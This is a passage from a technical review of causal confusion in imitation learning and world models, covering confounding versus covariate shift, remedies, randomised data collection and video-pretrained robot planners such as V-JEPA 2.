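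Guo and colleagues proved that this holds for any training set and any loss that is a function of the prediction error. If the head can represent every function of its inputs, subtracting the proposal from the best clones of the operator gives exactly the best corrections. They distinguish this from the inertia and copycat problems because the misleading input is part of the target here, whereas in those problems it only happens to predict the target.

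A clone trained on enough takeovers could be excellent, so the theorem does not imply that the resulting policy must be bad. The harm comes from giving a small network a much harder task than correcting a good proposal. The paper's solution is to stop feeding the proposal to the head. With two hours of human data, the full method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent. Without that input, the head can still learn to cancel the proposal, though less easily, because the large model bases its proposal on much the same images that the head sees.

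### Drift as a rival explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures are mostly due to covariate shift rather than causal errors. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common while the right response to each stays the same. The shift arises through feedback when a clone's small mistake takes it into a situation the expert rarely encountered, where it is more likely to make another.

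If a clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. If the expert shows what to do in the situations the clone reaches, the upper bound on expected mistakes is proportional to Tε in favourable cases. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

Spencer and colleagues point out that the previous state and action, the supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' analysis, were fully observed. With unlimited data that included every situation, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They therefore blame limited data and networks that cannot represent the expert. They repeated experiments in which others had reported poor cloning, this time with better optimisation and different networks, and got reasonable results. On the standard version of Hopper, a clone trained on 25 demonstrations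 scored 3,258 on average, compared with 3,554 for the expert.

They accept that a confounder the learner cannot observe would cause failures even with unlimited data. A designer can therefore tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the expert still responds the same way to what the learner sees. P(expert's action | learner's observation) is the same in the new conditions as in the log if drift is the whole problem, but may change if a hidden confounder is responsible. To check this, the designer could record a few new demonstrations after the shift and compare the expert's actions with those in the log where the learner's inputs match.

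In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) constructed an example with only one decision, so drift is impossible. An expert chooses between two routes to a goal. The sheltered route succeeds three-quarters of the time, while the exposed route succeeds only when there is no wind. In training, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes are equally good. The expert cannot sense the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The learner cannot see which way the expert is facing, but it has a compass that shows this, except that wind reverses the reading.

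In the log, the expert takes the sheltered route 86 per cent of the time when the compass points to it, and the exposed route 60 per cent of the time when the compass points to that. A clone that picks the likeliest action therefore follows the compass. This works much less well once the wind blows three-quarters of the time:

| Policy | Success, training wind | Success, stronger wind |
|---|---|---|
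| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Clone that follows the compass | 69% | 40% |
| Always take the sheltered route | 75% | 75% |

When the compass points to the sheltered route, the expert takes it only 40 per cent of the time in the stronger wind, down from 86 per cent. That change would reveal the hidden confounder. Tagor and colleagues also proved that remedies for drift that give some observations more weight in training cannot help, because following the compass already fits the log best at every reading.

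Correcting for confounding doesn't prevent drift either. Tagor and colleagues used a known causal graph to remove misleading inputs from clones that steered simulated robots through mazes. The clones achieved 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but 71 per cent in a large one, where early errors had longer to build up. Methods that combined the same correction with practice in the maze averaged about 90 per cent across all tasks.

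Drift better explains the results of de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar experiment, because the clone could see everything that determined the expert's action. The confounding explanation applies when the expert knows something the learner does not. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested such a case in a simulated recommendation system. Imitation was optimal while the hidden context had the same distribution as in the log, and became steadily worse as that distribution shifted.

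### The interventional risk gap

Hidden confounders also cause errors in models that predict the results of actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies language-model agents that coordinate several modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. Such an agent might learn from old logs to predict what each module will do next.

Suppose delivery takes three days when the warehouse is quiet and five when it is busy, and the warehouse is busy half the time. An express upgrade saves one day. Staff upgrade every order on quiet days and none on busy days, but the log does not record how busy the warehouse was. Every upgraded order in the log took two days, so a model trained on the log predicts two days for any upgrade. If an agent upgrades orders regardless of how busy the warehouse is, they will take three days on average. The model's prediction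 is then a day too low on average, which adds 1 to its mean squared error however many orders the log contains.

Song and Cai call this the interventional risk gap. They proved that even the best predictor of the logged data has an expected squared error under intervention of at least

E[(m(x, a) − f(x, a))²]

where f is its prediction for action a in observed state x, and m is the true average result of taking that action there. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the bound is the square of the hidden cause's effect multiplied by how much intervening changes that cause's average. In the delivery example, a quiet warehouse saves two days, and the share of quiet days among upgraded orders falls from 1 to 0.5, which again gives (2 × 0.5)² = 1.

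The error can spread from one module to others. If a downstream module doubles any error it receives, the squared error added there is four times as large. Errors can also shrink or cancel out as they spread.

More logs of the same kind would not close this gap, but recording what influenced the original choices or randomising some actions could. Song and Cai also calculated how many opportunities are needed to detect every real connection between modules. With ten connections, a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing each response, 14 opportunities per connection are enough if the relevant action occurs in half of them. If it occurs in only 5 per cent, 133 are needed. This guarantee does not cover false connections.

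In the paper's simulations, the error of a model trained on observational data rose from 0.04 to 16.3 as the hidden cause grew stronger, while the error of a model with the correct causal graph stayed at 0.04. The evidence from language-model agents is less direct. On a set of household tasks, the paper's full system succeeded 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for an agent with an observational world model and 41.8 per cent for one with no world model. But an agent given the true causal graph reached only 42.5 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from how the full system used the information.

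### Remedies and what they cost

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change how each demonstration starts so that the learner needs neither expert queries nor rewards. In a driving simulator, for example, a designer might place the pedestrian at random and then let the expert drive. The pedestrian's starting position affects both the camera image and the expert's braking, so the learner keeps the part of the image that shows the pedestrian. The position does not affect whether the brake light is on at the start, so the learner masks the light.

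The method keeps a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and an action that soon follows. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that it never masks a real cause if the statistical tests are correct and some further assumptions hold. In particular, the expert must follow the same rule throughout and must not be misled by irrelevant features. The method may still keep some misleading features. Pfrommer and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simple control tasks.

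If the designer knows which input is misleading, removing it is easier, but this can also remove useful information. A policy's previous action is usually similar to its next one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information that helps predict the next. Wen and colleagues instead trained the policy's internal features so that another network could recover the previous action from them no better than from the next action alone. This method needs only the existing log, and it improved performance across their robot tasks.

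Rebalancing the log also avoids collecting new data. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common against a white background, and the robot learned to rely on this correlation. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate in tests against a white background from 44 to 84 per cent. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that concentrating on logged examples where the model was uncertain or wrong reduced causal confusion in fewer training steps. Neither method can help if the misleading feature and the action always occur together in the log.

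A robot can create such examples through practice. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a robot packed groceries according to written instructions. A policy trained on exploratory data packed the wrong item in 3 of 20 trials before practice and in none afterwards, though a difference that small could be due to chance. A policy trained on standard demonstrations still failed to attend to the item named in the instruction after practice, so practice may help only if the earlier data are varied enough.

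| Remedy | What it requires | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the expert (DAgger) | An expert available throughout training | Hundreds to tens of thousands of answers in de Haan and colleagues' tests | The expert may respond to things the learner cannot sense |
| Hiding features and running the policy | Separate features, a safe place to act and a reward for each episode | Tens of episodes on simple tasks | Harder when features mix causes and nuisances |
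| Varying the starting states | Control of the starting state, new demonstrations and separate features | No expert queries or rewards | May keep misleading features |
| Masking a known input | Knowledge of which input misleads | Retraining only | Can remove useful information |
| Adjusting with a causal graph | A correct graph, including where hidden causes act | No new data | Does not stop drift |
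| Rebalancing the log | Examples where the feature and the action come apart | No new data | Cannot add missing examples |
| Practice with human corrections | A robot, a safe place to practise and an operator | Two hours of human data in Guo and colleagues' socket task | Mistakes happen on real equipment |

### Low error on the log, poor results in use

The usual warning sign is a policy that predicts held-out records well but performs badly when it acts. Held-out records come from the same expert in the same conditions, so they contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes copycat agents as having low training and validation error but performing poorly in the environment. An even clearer sign is that adding an input improves prediction but worsens performance.

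*APT* (2026) proves that when the scene almost determines the instruction in a robot's training data, a policy that ignores instructions can have nearly the same loss as one that follows them. Suppose each scene comes with its usual instruction 99 per cent of the time and one alternative the rest of the time. A policy that ignores the instruction can then achieve a loss at most 0.056 higher (using natural logarithms) than the best policy that uses it, but it would fail whenever somebody asked for the alternative.

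Poor results in use do not show whether drift or confounding is responsible, or which input is causing the problem. Changing one input at a time can help identify that input. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports tests that set a driving model's speed input to zero or 100 metres per second, whatever the camera showed. If a false reading like this changes how a model drives when the camera images clearly contradict it, the model relies too heavily on the speed input.

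There may also be no clear sign of the error until conditions change. In Tagor and colleagues' example, the clone that followed the compass succeeded 69 per cent of the time in the training wind, and the expert succeeded 75 per cent of the time. That gap would be easy to mistake for noise.

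## Choosing between more data and more randomised actions

A designer who suspects that a log is misleading can collect more records of the same kind or new records in which some actions are random. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, even a long log contains no evidence of what the alternatives would have done. Once some actions are random, more records and a larger random share both add evidence, so the designer has to decide which is easier to increase. Ghosh and colleagues varied the number of records and the random share separately. In their datasets, each agent acts at random with probability σ, the interventional strength, and otherwise follows the expert.

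### How many records the random actions require

Finding out whether the button works took 67 forced presses. Suppose that instead of running a separate experiment, we randomise 5 per cent of the actions during normal operation, and half of those random actions are presses. Each record then has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of containing a random press, so we need 67 / 0.025 = 2,680 records to get 67 random presses on average. To be 95 per cent sure of getting at least 67, we need about 3,300.

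The number of records needed rises quickly if the effect depends on two agents. Suppose the light responds only when one agent presses the button while another holds down a switch, and each agent independently randomises 5 per cent of its actions. The chance that both act at random and choose this combination is 0.025² = 0.000625, so 67 examples require about 107,200 records.

| Share of random actions (σ) | Records needed, one agent | Records needed, two agents |
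|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,400 | 2,680,000 |
| 5% | 2,680 | 107,200 |
| 20% | 670 | 6,700 |
| 50% | 268 | 1,072 |

With one agent, all of these logs contain about 134 random actions, so a smaller share of random actions only makes collection take longer. With two agents, a smaller share also increases the number of random actions each agent would take, from 536 at σ = 50 per cent to about 5,360 at σ = 5 per cent.

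These figures assume that the log marks which actions were random. In the timer machine, the light is on after 80 per cent of ordinary presses and 50 per cent of random ones. If 5 per cent of actions are random but unmarked, the light is on after 78.5 per cent of all presses, compared with 80 per cent in the wired machine. Distinguishing those two figures by the same method would take about 53,000 records, even if we knew σ.

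Ghosh and colleagues don't need such marks because they assume that an agent's hidden intentions affect the environment only through its actions. For example, a driver's intention to run a yellow light cannot move the car unless the driver presses the accelerator. The timer machine violates this assumption because the timer affects the machine's light directly.

Even under that assumption, agents that share a plan can mislead a learner. If one agent always pushes a door while its partner turns the handle, a learner that considers only the first agent will conclude that pushing opens the door. The remedy is to condition on everyone's actions:

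P(s′ | do(aᵢ), h) = Σ P(s′ | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, h) P(a₋ᵢ | h)

Here s′ is the next state, aᵢ is one agent's action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, h is the recorded history, and the sum runs over everything the others might do. This is a form of back-door adjustment. It works only if the data contain each relevant combination of actions, so the agents need some randomness in their actions.

### The error bound

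Ghosh and colleagues turned this counting argument into a bound on how wrong a learned world model can be about the value of a new policy:

|V̂ − V| ≤ (2γR / (1 − γ)²) × (J / √(Nσⁿ) + ε)

V is the policy's true expected total reward, V̂ is the world model's prediction of it, R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. N is the number of recorded transitions and n is the number of agents. J depends on the number of states and actions and on how often the rarest state occurs. ε is the part of the error that comes from the neural network and does not shrink with more data.

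The proof has three steps:

1. If the agents have K possible combinations of actions between them, any one combination occurs in a given state with probability at least σⁿ/K. The number of examples of it therefore grows in proportion to Nσⁿ.
2. The error in an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.
3. Small errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, which produces the factor in front.

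For one agent, doubling the randomness σ has the same effect on the bound as doubling the data. For two agents, doubling σ has the same effect as using four times as much data, and for four agents, sixteen times as much. If σ stays fixed, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The bound is a poor guide to exact numbers. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows an error of up to 1.8R in the predicted value, when the largest possible value is 10R. The proof also covers only tabular problems, which have a finite number of states and actions. Two of the three tasks in the experiments have continuous states, so the bound is only a qualitative guide for them.

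### What happened in the experiments

The three tasks are simulations in which agents have to coordinate. In Two-Door, two agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In Give-Way, two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and one has to step into a notch to let the other pass. In Navigation, a group of agents must reach their goals without colliding. Ghosh and colleagues collected data at values of σ up to 0.99 and trained 1,240 world models of six designs on 295 datasets.

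An algorithm called PCMCI+ estimated a causal graph from each dataset by testing whether each variable helps to predict another at a later step, once other relevant variables are taken into account. The measure of graph error compares the eigenvalues of the estimated graph's matrix with those of the true graph's matrix. Other measures, including a count of wrong arrows, showed the same trend.

Prediction error is the mean squared error in the next state divided by that state's variance, so a model that always predicted the average would score 1. The main test used adversarial policies, which behaved very differently from the expert.

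Graph error fell steadily as σ rose in all three tasks. Prediction error under adversarial policies also fell, by up to two orders of magnitude in Navigation. Adding episodes at a fixed σ had little effect. In Give-Way, for instance, the pattern was much the same with about 120,000 transitions as with about 30,000. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the content of the trajectories matters more than their number.

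However, the increase in data was much smaller than the increase in randomness. At σ = 0.01, both agents in Give-Way act at random in about 3 of every 30,000 transitions. Quadrupling the data to 120,000 transitions raises that count to about 12, whereas increasing σ to 0.25 without adding data raises it to about 1,875. Increasing randomness was the more effective of the two changes tested, but a much larger increase in data might also have helped.

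In Two-Door, more random actions clearly reduced prediction error only with the larger dataset. Ghosh and colleagues report that error fell in all three tasks, but their detailed results for Two-Door show no clear trend with about 84,000 transitions. With about 2 million, the error under adversarial policies fell roughly tenfold as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.99. The smaller datasets had apparently left the models too undertrained to benefit from random actions.

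Some errors had other causes. In a version of Two-Door where the door opened three steps after an agent operated it, the algorithm never found the connection if it looked back fewer than three steps. In Navigation, each agent had 12 distance readings that largely duplicated one another, and removing them reduced prediction error by a factor of up to 157. A designer should check for problems like these before collecting more data or randomising more actions.

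### Did better graphs produce the better predictions?

Graph error and prediction error both fell as σ rose, so a more accurate graph might explain the better predictions. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by comparing models that used the estimated graph with a model that did not.

The graph acted as a soft mask on the model's inputs. Each possible arrow had a weight of α/(α + p), where p is the p-value from the statistical test and α is 0.005. An arrow with p = 0.00005 had a weight of 0.99, and one with p = 0.5 had a weight of 0.01. The model multiplied each input by the largest weight among the arrows leaving it, so inputs that appeared to affect nothing had little influence on the model's output.

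Across all the models, worse graphs went with better predictions. The tasks differed greatly in their number of variables and size of error, so combining them reversed the relationship found within comparable groups (Simpson's paradox). Within those groups, graph error and prediction error had a positive correlation of up to 0.59 under adversarial policies. But the correlation was 0.69 for the model that never received a graph, so it could not have come from using the graph. When Ghosh and colleagues held σ fixed, the overall correlation fell to −0.01, because random actions had improved the graphs and the predictions separately.

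This result applies only to using a graph as an input mask, which can hide an input completely but cannot specify that the input affects one part of the next state and not another. In Two-Door, the mask left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs unmasked at every level of σ, so the model did not receive most of the information in the graph. Masking gave no significant gain in the comparison across all conditions, but in Give-Way at σ = 0.99 the masked model's error was about a tenth of the unmasked model's.

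The mask helped after some changes to the environment. When Ghosh and colleagues stretched the Two-Door room, the masked model's error was 0.53 times the unmasked model's if agents could see only part of the room, but the mask made predictions worse if they could see all of it. The mask gave no significant benefit when the researchers rotated the room, which changed what each coordinate meant, or when they let agents walk through one wall and reappear at the opposite one, which changed the rules of movement.

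The mask helped most when the doors' states were swapped, so that the blue door was open and the red one closed. No model predicted the doors well, but the mask kept the unfamiliar door signals from affecting predictions of the agents' own states. The masked model's error on those states was 0.03, compared with 2.37 for the unmasked model.

A wrong mask can greatly increase a model's error. In a separate test on noughts and crosses, Ghosh and colleagues gave some models masks with the right number of arrows in random places. In designs where the mask controlled the inputs to each prediction, every run of these models did worse than those with the correct mask. With a million games of training data, their error was 10,000 to 100,000 times as large. A designer who is unsure of the graph would do better to leave the mask out.

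### When random actions become too common

More randomness does not always produce better data. In Give-Way, agents that move almost entirely at random rarely reach the coordination states, where one agent has to let the other pass. At σ = 0.99, the data covered only 13 per cent of these states. The error bound assumes that the frequency of the rarest state does not depend on σ, but when Ghosh and colleagues used the measured frequencies instead, the bound rose again at high σ.

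The best share of randomised actions therefore depends on how the agents will behave in use. Under adversarial policies in Give-Way, the most random training data gave the lowest error. Under near-optimal policies, error was lowest with σ between 0.25 and 0.5 and rose steeply at 0.99. Very high randomness also harmed transfer to altered layouts.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how random movement limits an agent's range. On a map 64 units wide, an agent that chose a new random direction at every step covered only about 10 units per episode, while one that roughly kept to a randomly chosen direction covered about 28. Most of the methods tested did badly when trained on data from the first agent. A world model used for planning did better, since it only had to learn what each movement did. Each episode also began at a random location, so the short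 trajectories could still cover the map collectively.

### Coverage or intervention?

Random actions also take agents to new states, so the improvement might come mostly from seeing more states rather than from seeing different actions in the same state. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in noughts and crosses, where expert players who never deviate repeat a single game. That game covers at most 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards, no matter how many times they play it.

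The experiment used three kinds of training set. The first came from games with random moves. The second kept the same boards but replaced every move with the expert's choice. The third varied the moves only on the few boards that occur in the expert game. The models were then tested on moves that had not appeared in training.

Training on more boards improved predictions, but training on different moves from the same board improved them far more. When board coverage was equal, data with random moves gave better predictions than data with expert moves in every comparison. With a causal mask, even the third set was enough to predict most of the new moves.

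This rules out variety of boards as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the moves had to be random. The first set covered many combinations of board and move that the second lacked. In noughts and crosses, the board and the move completely determine the next board, so no hidden cause can confound the result. Varied moves from any other source should have worked as well as random ones. Ghosh and colleagues did not run the same comparison on their three main tasks.

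However, coverage is not always enough. The original button records contain every combination of button and light, but an agent cannot tell from them whether the button works, as it could from random presses.

Even when the actions are already random, it still matters which parts of the environment the data covers. Sobal and colleagues trained their planning model on 3 million transitions from a map with two rooms, and it reached goals in the room it hadn't started in 79.6 per cent of the time. When they trained it on the same amount of data but with no trajectories that passed through the door between the rooms, its success rate fell to 34.4 per cent.

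Other work on learning from fixed datasets also suggests that coverage matters. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) attributes failures to world models trained on too few states, which lets policies exploit the models' errors during training and then reach unfamiliar states when deployed. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that, in a scheduling problem, coverage of state–action pairs mattered more than the quality of the recorded solutions, so random solutions made good training data.

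Varied actions from any source may be enough if there are no hidden confounders, but otherwise the designer needs random ones.

### Random actions on real equipment

Random actions are harmless in a simulation, but on a real machine they can break something or hurt someone. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, and treat reducing the number of random actions as a matter of both safety and efficiency. However, the data will contain no evidence about the actions that a safety layer blocks.

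Small disturbances may be enough for an agent that only has to imitate an expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, studied continuous control, where an imitating agent's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation that grew by 10 per cent at each step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

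They proved that adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations prevents this exponential growth, provided that the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise takes the system slightly off course, so the data show how the expert corrects it. The noise can have a fixed size and be equal in all directions, and unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require repeatedly asking the expert for corrections. It teaches the clone to stay near the expert's path but provides little evidence about what happens far from it.

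In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) varied a real robot's instructions instead of adding noise to its movements. One AI model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as stacking or sliding an object, often in unusual wording, and another controlled the robot's attempts. Limits on the joints prevented drastic movements, and the robot retrieved objects that drifted out of reach. The robot could collect data for up to eight hours without supervision.

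Video world models trained on six hours of this play predicted successful actions about as accurately as models trained on six hours of human demonstrations, but they were better at predicting events such as missed grasps, slips and collisions. Their error for missed grasps, measured by visual difference, was 0.066, compared with 0.080 for the models trained on demonstrations. More data helped once the data were varied enough. Predictions generally kept improving as the amount of play data rose to 30 hours, whereas extra demonstrations brought only marginal gains.

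Variety alone did not guarantee accurate predictions. Yin and colleagues also asked people to play freely with the objects by remote control. The world model trained on this play was the least accurate at predicting how often 18 robot policies would succeed. Yin and colleagues suggest that people behaved too differently from the policies, which fits the finding in Give-Way that the best training data depend on how the agents will later behave.

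### Targeted exploration

A designer can use fewer random actions by choosing when to take them. For noughts and crosses, Ghosh and colleagues calculated how many games it would take to cover 90 per cent of the test moves, each of which departed once from expert play. When every move had the same chance of being random, the best chance was about 28 per cent, which required 112 games. When all moves were random, 100 games covered only 32 per cent of the test moves, because the players soon departed from expert play.

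Making exactly one random move per game, at a random point, required 49 times fewer games than making every move random. It saved less compared with the best uniform setting. Timing also mattered, since random moves made only in the opening never covered more than 74 per cent of the test moves, and those made only at the end never covered more than 28 per cent.

Several agents can need even fewer records if they randomise at the same moments. In the two-agent button example, suppose both agents act at random in the same 5 per cent of records but choose their actions independently. The required combination occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so we need 5,360 records instead of 107,200. Ghosh and colleagues note that their proofs would need updating for targeted interventions that might disrupt the agents' coordination. The rule for choosing random actions must also not depend on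 hidden causes, or it would reintroduce the confounding that randomising was meant to remove.

An agent can also choose its own experiments. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that learns a library of probing behaviours and, on entering a new environment, selects those expected to reveal the most about it. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten (2026) had an agent plan both to reach a goal and to gain information about its world model. By its tenth episode, it kept a simulated pendulum upright 75 per cent of the time. When it planned only for the goal, the agent failed to reach it in that episode on three of the control tasks, including the pendulum, although a random policy succeeded on all three.

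Yin and colleagues considered a similar approach for their robot but found it hard to use reliably. The world model's uncertainty estimates were an unstable guide to action, and the model needed frequent updates as new data arrived. The robot's exploration could also drift, making the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. Their simpler method produced many redundant trajectories but could run overnight.

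## Combining passive video with a little interaction data

Robots collect interaction data slowly. Even Yin and colleagues' robot, which could play unsupervised, did so for at most eight hours at a time. The internet contains millions of hours of video, but almost none of it includes the commands that produced the movements. A common way to use both sources is to train a model to predict video without actions, then add the agent's actions as an input and train it on a small set of interaction data.

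### What each kind of data can supply

An action-free world model estimates P(next | past), while an action-conditioned one estimates P(next | past, a), where a is the agent's action. The first probability is an average of the second:

P(next | past) = Σₐ P(a | past) P(next | past, a)

Suppose that in videos of people reaching for a cup, the cup rises 70 per cent of the time, and their fingers are hidden. They might close their fingers only 70 per cent of the time and lift the cup whenever they do, or they might always close them and have the cup slip 30 per cent of the time. A model that predicts a rise with probability 0.7 is equally accurate in both cases. But a robot that always closed its fingers, and gripped as well as those people, would lift the cup every time in the first case and 70 per cent of the time in the second.

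A better camera angle would answer that question, but it still wouldn't show which command closes this particular robot's gripper. The robot needs its own data to learn that. It can learn what a cup looks like and that unsupported objects fall from the video alone.

### How V-JEPA 2 uses the two datasets

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot data, a ratio of at least 16,000 to 1.

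The first stage trains two networks together on video with some patches hidden. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called features, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden patches. The target features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the whole video. Because the model predicts features instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues note that the model's predictions at this stage do not directly account for the causal effect of an agent's actions.

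In the second stage, they kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on 23,000 short recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people control a robot arm remotely. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels. At each quarter-second step, the predictor receives the features of the current frame, the state of the arm and an action, and estimates the features of the next frame.

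An action here is the measured change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between two frames. The model therefore learns how the gripper's movements change the scene, and a separate controller converts the chosen movement into motor commands.

To use the predictor, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The planner looks for the action a that minimises

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

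where s is the state of the arm, z and z_goal are the features of the current and goal images, and P is the predictor. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 800 candidate actions at random.
2. Predict the features that each would lead to, and measure their distance from the goal's features.
3. Draw new candidates around the best ones, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Carry out the resulting action, take a new picture and start again.

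Each action took 16 seconds to plan. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a cloned policy trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on all of Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with actions | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
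| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, the planner also received pictures of two intermediate steps and switched between them after a fixed number of actions, so a person had done the long-range planning.

A second comparison used Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. After fine-tuning on Droid with actions as input, it reached the goal position in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. However, Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, even with 80 candidates per round instead of 800. The result shows that Cosmos was less practical as a planner, but does not establish that it had learned less about the effects of actions.

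The action-conditioned model also made systematic errors. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer from the image which direction each movement would take. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test where the gripper needed to move 10 cm, the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5 cm in the right direction. Replanning after every action can correct such an error, but errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead.

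### Later versions and missing variables

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the first stage of training. The loss now covers visible patches as well as hidden ones, and applies to several intermediate layers of the encoder. This encourages the features to record more detail about where things are. On real robots, the new version's success rate at grasping was 20 percentage points higher than the original's.

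A camera does not record some variables, such as how hard a gripper is squeezing, so better features learned from video alone cannot include them. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) learns touch features from videos of hands holding objects and a limited amount of touch data. In a task that required lifting an object at least 10 cm with no more than 8 newtons of force, its planner succeeded in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for a planner that used V-JEPA 2.1. In one scene, the V-JEPA 2.1 planner squeezed with 8.9 newtons but lifted the object only 8.2 cm.

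### How much the video contributes

The comparison with Octo does not isolate the benefit of video, because Octo copies actions while V-JEPA 2 plans them. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) comes closer to isolating it by adding V-JEPA 2's features to an existing kind of robot policy. On a real task, moving a bowl onto a plate, the policy with these features did better than the original even when trained on a fifth as many trajectories.

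Pretraining the predictor has less consistent effects. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares a pretrained predictor with one trained from scratch. Pretraining raised success at putting a milk carton in a microwave from 52 to 68 per cent, but lowered success at putting a bottle in a cabinet from 78 to 64 per cent.

Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Features*, kept the pretrained predictor and added actions to it. They first trained it on about 66 million web videos, using features from a frozen image encoder, and then inserted a small "action block" after each layer. At first, these blocks pass their input through unchanged, so the model predicts what it did before. During training, they learn how each action should change the prediction. Designers can freeze the rest of the model, which reduces overfitting and lets several tasks share one video model. Baldassarre and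 colleagues found that models pretrained this way did better on simulated planning tasks than models trained from scratch.

Human video can also supply behaviour that is missing from the robot's demonstrations. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a policy pretrained on human video tried again after a failed grasp, even though the demonstrations never showed a second attempt. Two policies trained without human video never tried again. *VLA-JEPA* argues that retrying required only knowing when to reopen the gripper and try again, not new knowledge of physics.

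A robot that stays at one table may not need passive video. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) trained a small world model from scratch on about four hours of play, in which a person steered the robot through random interactions with nearby objects. A second model learned which actions were typical of the play data. The planner searched only among those actions, because the world model's predictions were less reliable for unfamiliar ones.

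The main test was to push a T-shaped block to the centre of a board. The planner brought it within 5 cm, at roughly the right angle, in 92 per cent of 100 starting positions. Two policies cloned from fewer than 100 careful demonstrations did so in 70 and 54 per cent. But these trials took place inside the learned world model, so a plan that exploited the model's errors would have counted as a success. Khorrambakht and colleagues also ran plans on the real robot, but did not measure a success rate there.

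The planner did best when it measured progress with a reward model trained on video of the demonstrations, without their actions. Replacing this model with a simple geometric measure of distance reduced the success rate from 92 to 81 per cent. Passive video therefore helped the planner measure progress towards the goal, while the play data provided information about the effects of the robot's actions.

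### Simulated mechanics

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), perhaps the most consequential open question is whether passively observed video can produce a true model of how an environment behaves, or whether this requires interaction and causal intervention.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models can discover simple physical laws. They wrote a two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes move and collide according to laws of classical mechanics, such as inertia and Newton's second law. A video model was given the first frames and had to generate the rest. The simulator could produce unlimited data without noise or visual clutter, so poor footage could not explain a failure.

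The results depended on how the test cases differed from the training cases:

- Within the training range, the models generalised perfectly.
- For new combinations of familiar elements, performance improved measurably with scale.
- Beyond the training range, the models failed, and scaling alone did not solve this.

Kang and colleagues found that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. If every ball in training moved at between 1 and 2 metres per second, such a model would make a ball that starts at 3 metres per second move too slowly. Colour had the most influence on which example the models imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained on videos of red balls and blue squares would therefore tend to treat a blue ball like a blue square, even though colour has no effect on motion.

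Giving a ball a new starting speed is an intervention on the initial state, so these models could not predict the results of interventions stronger than those in their data. The experiment shows that a model can train on many videos that obey a law without learning the law. It does not show that every video model would fail, and it provides little evidence about robots, since no agent acts in the videos.

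### New tasks and 500,000 training samples

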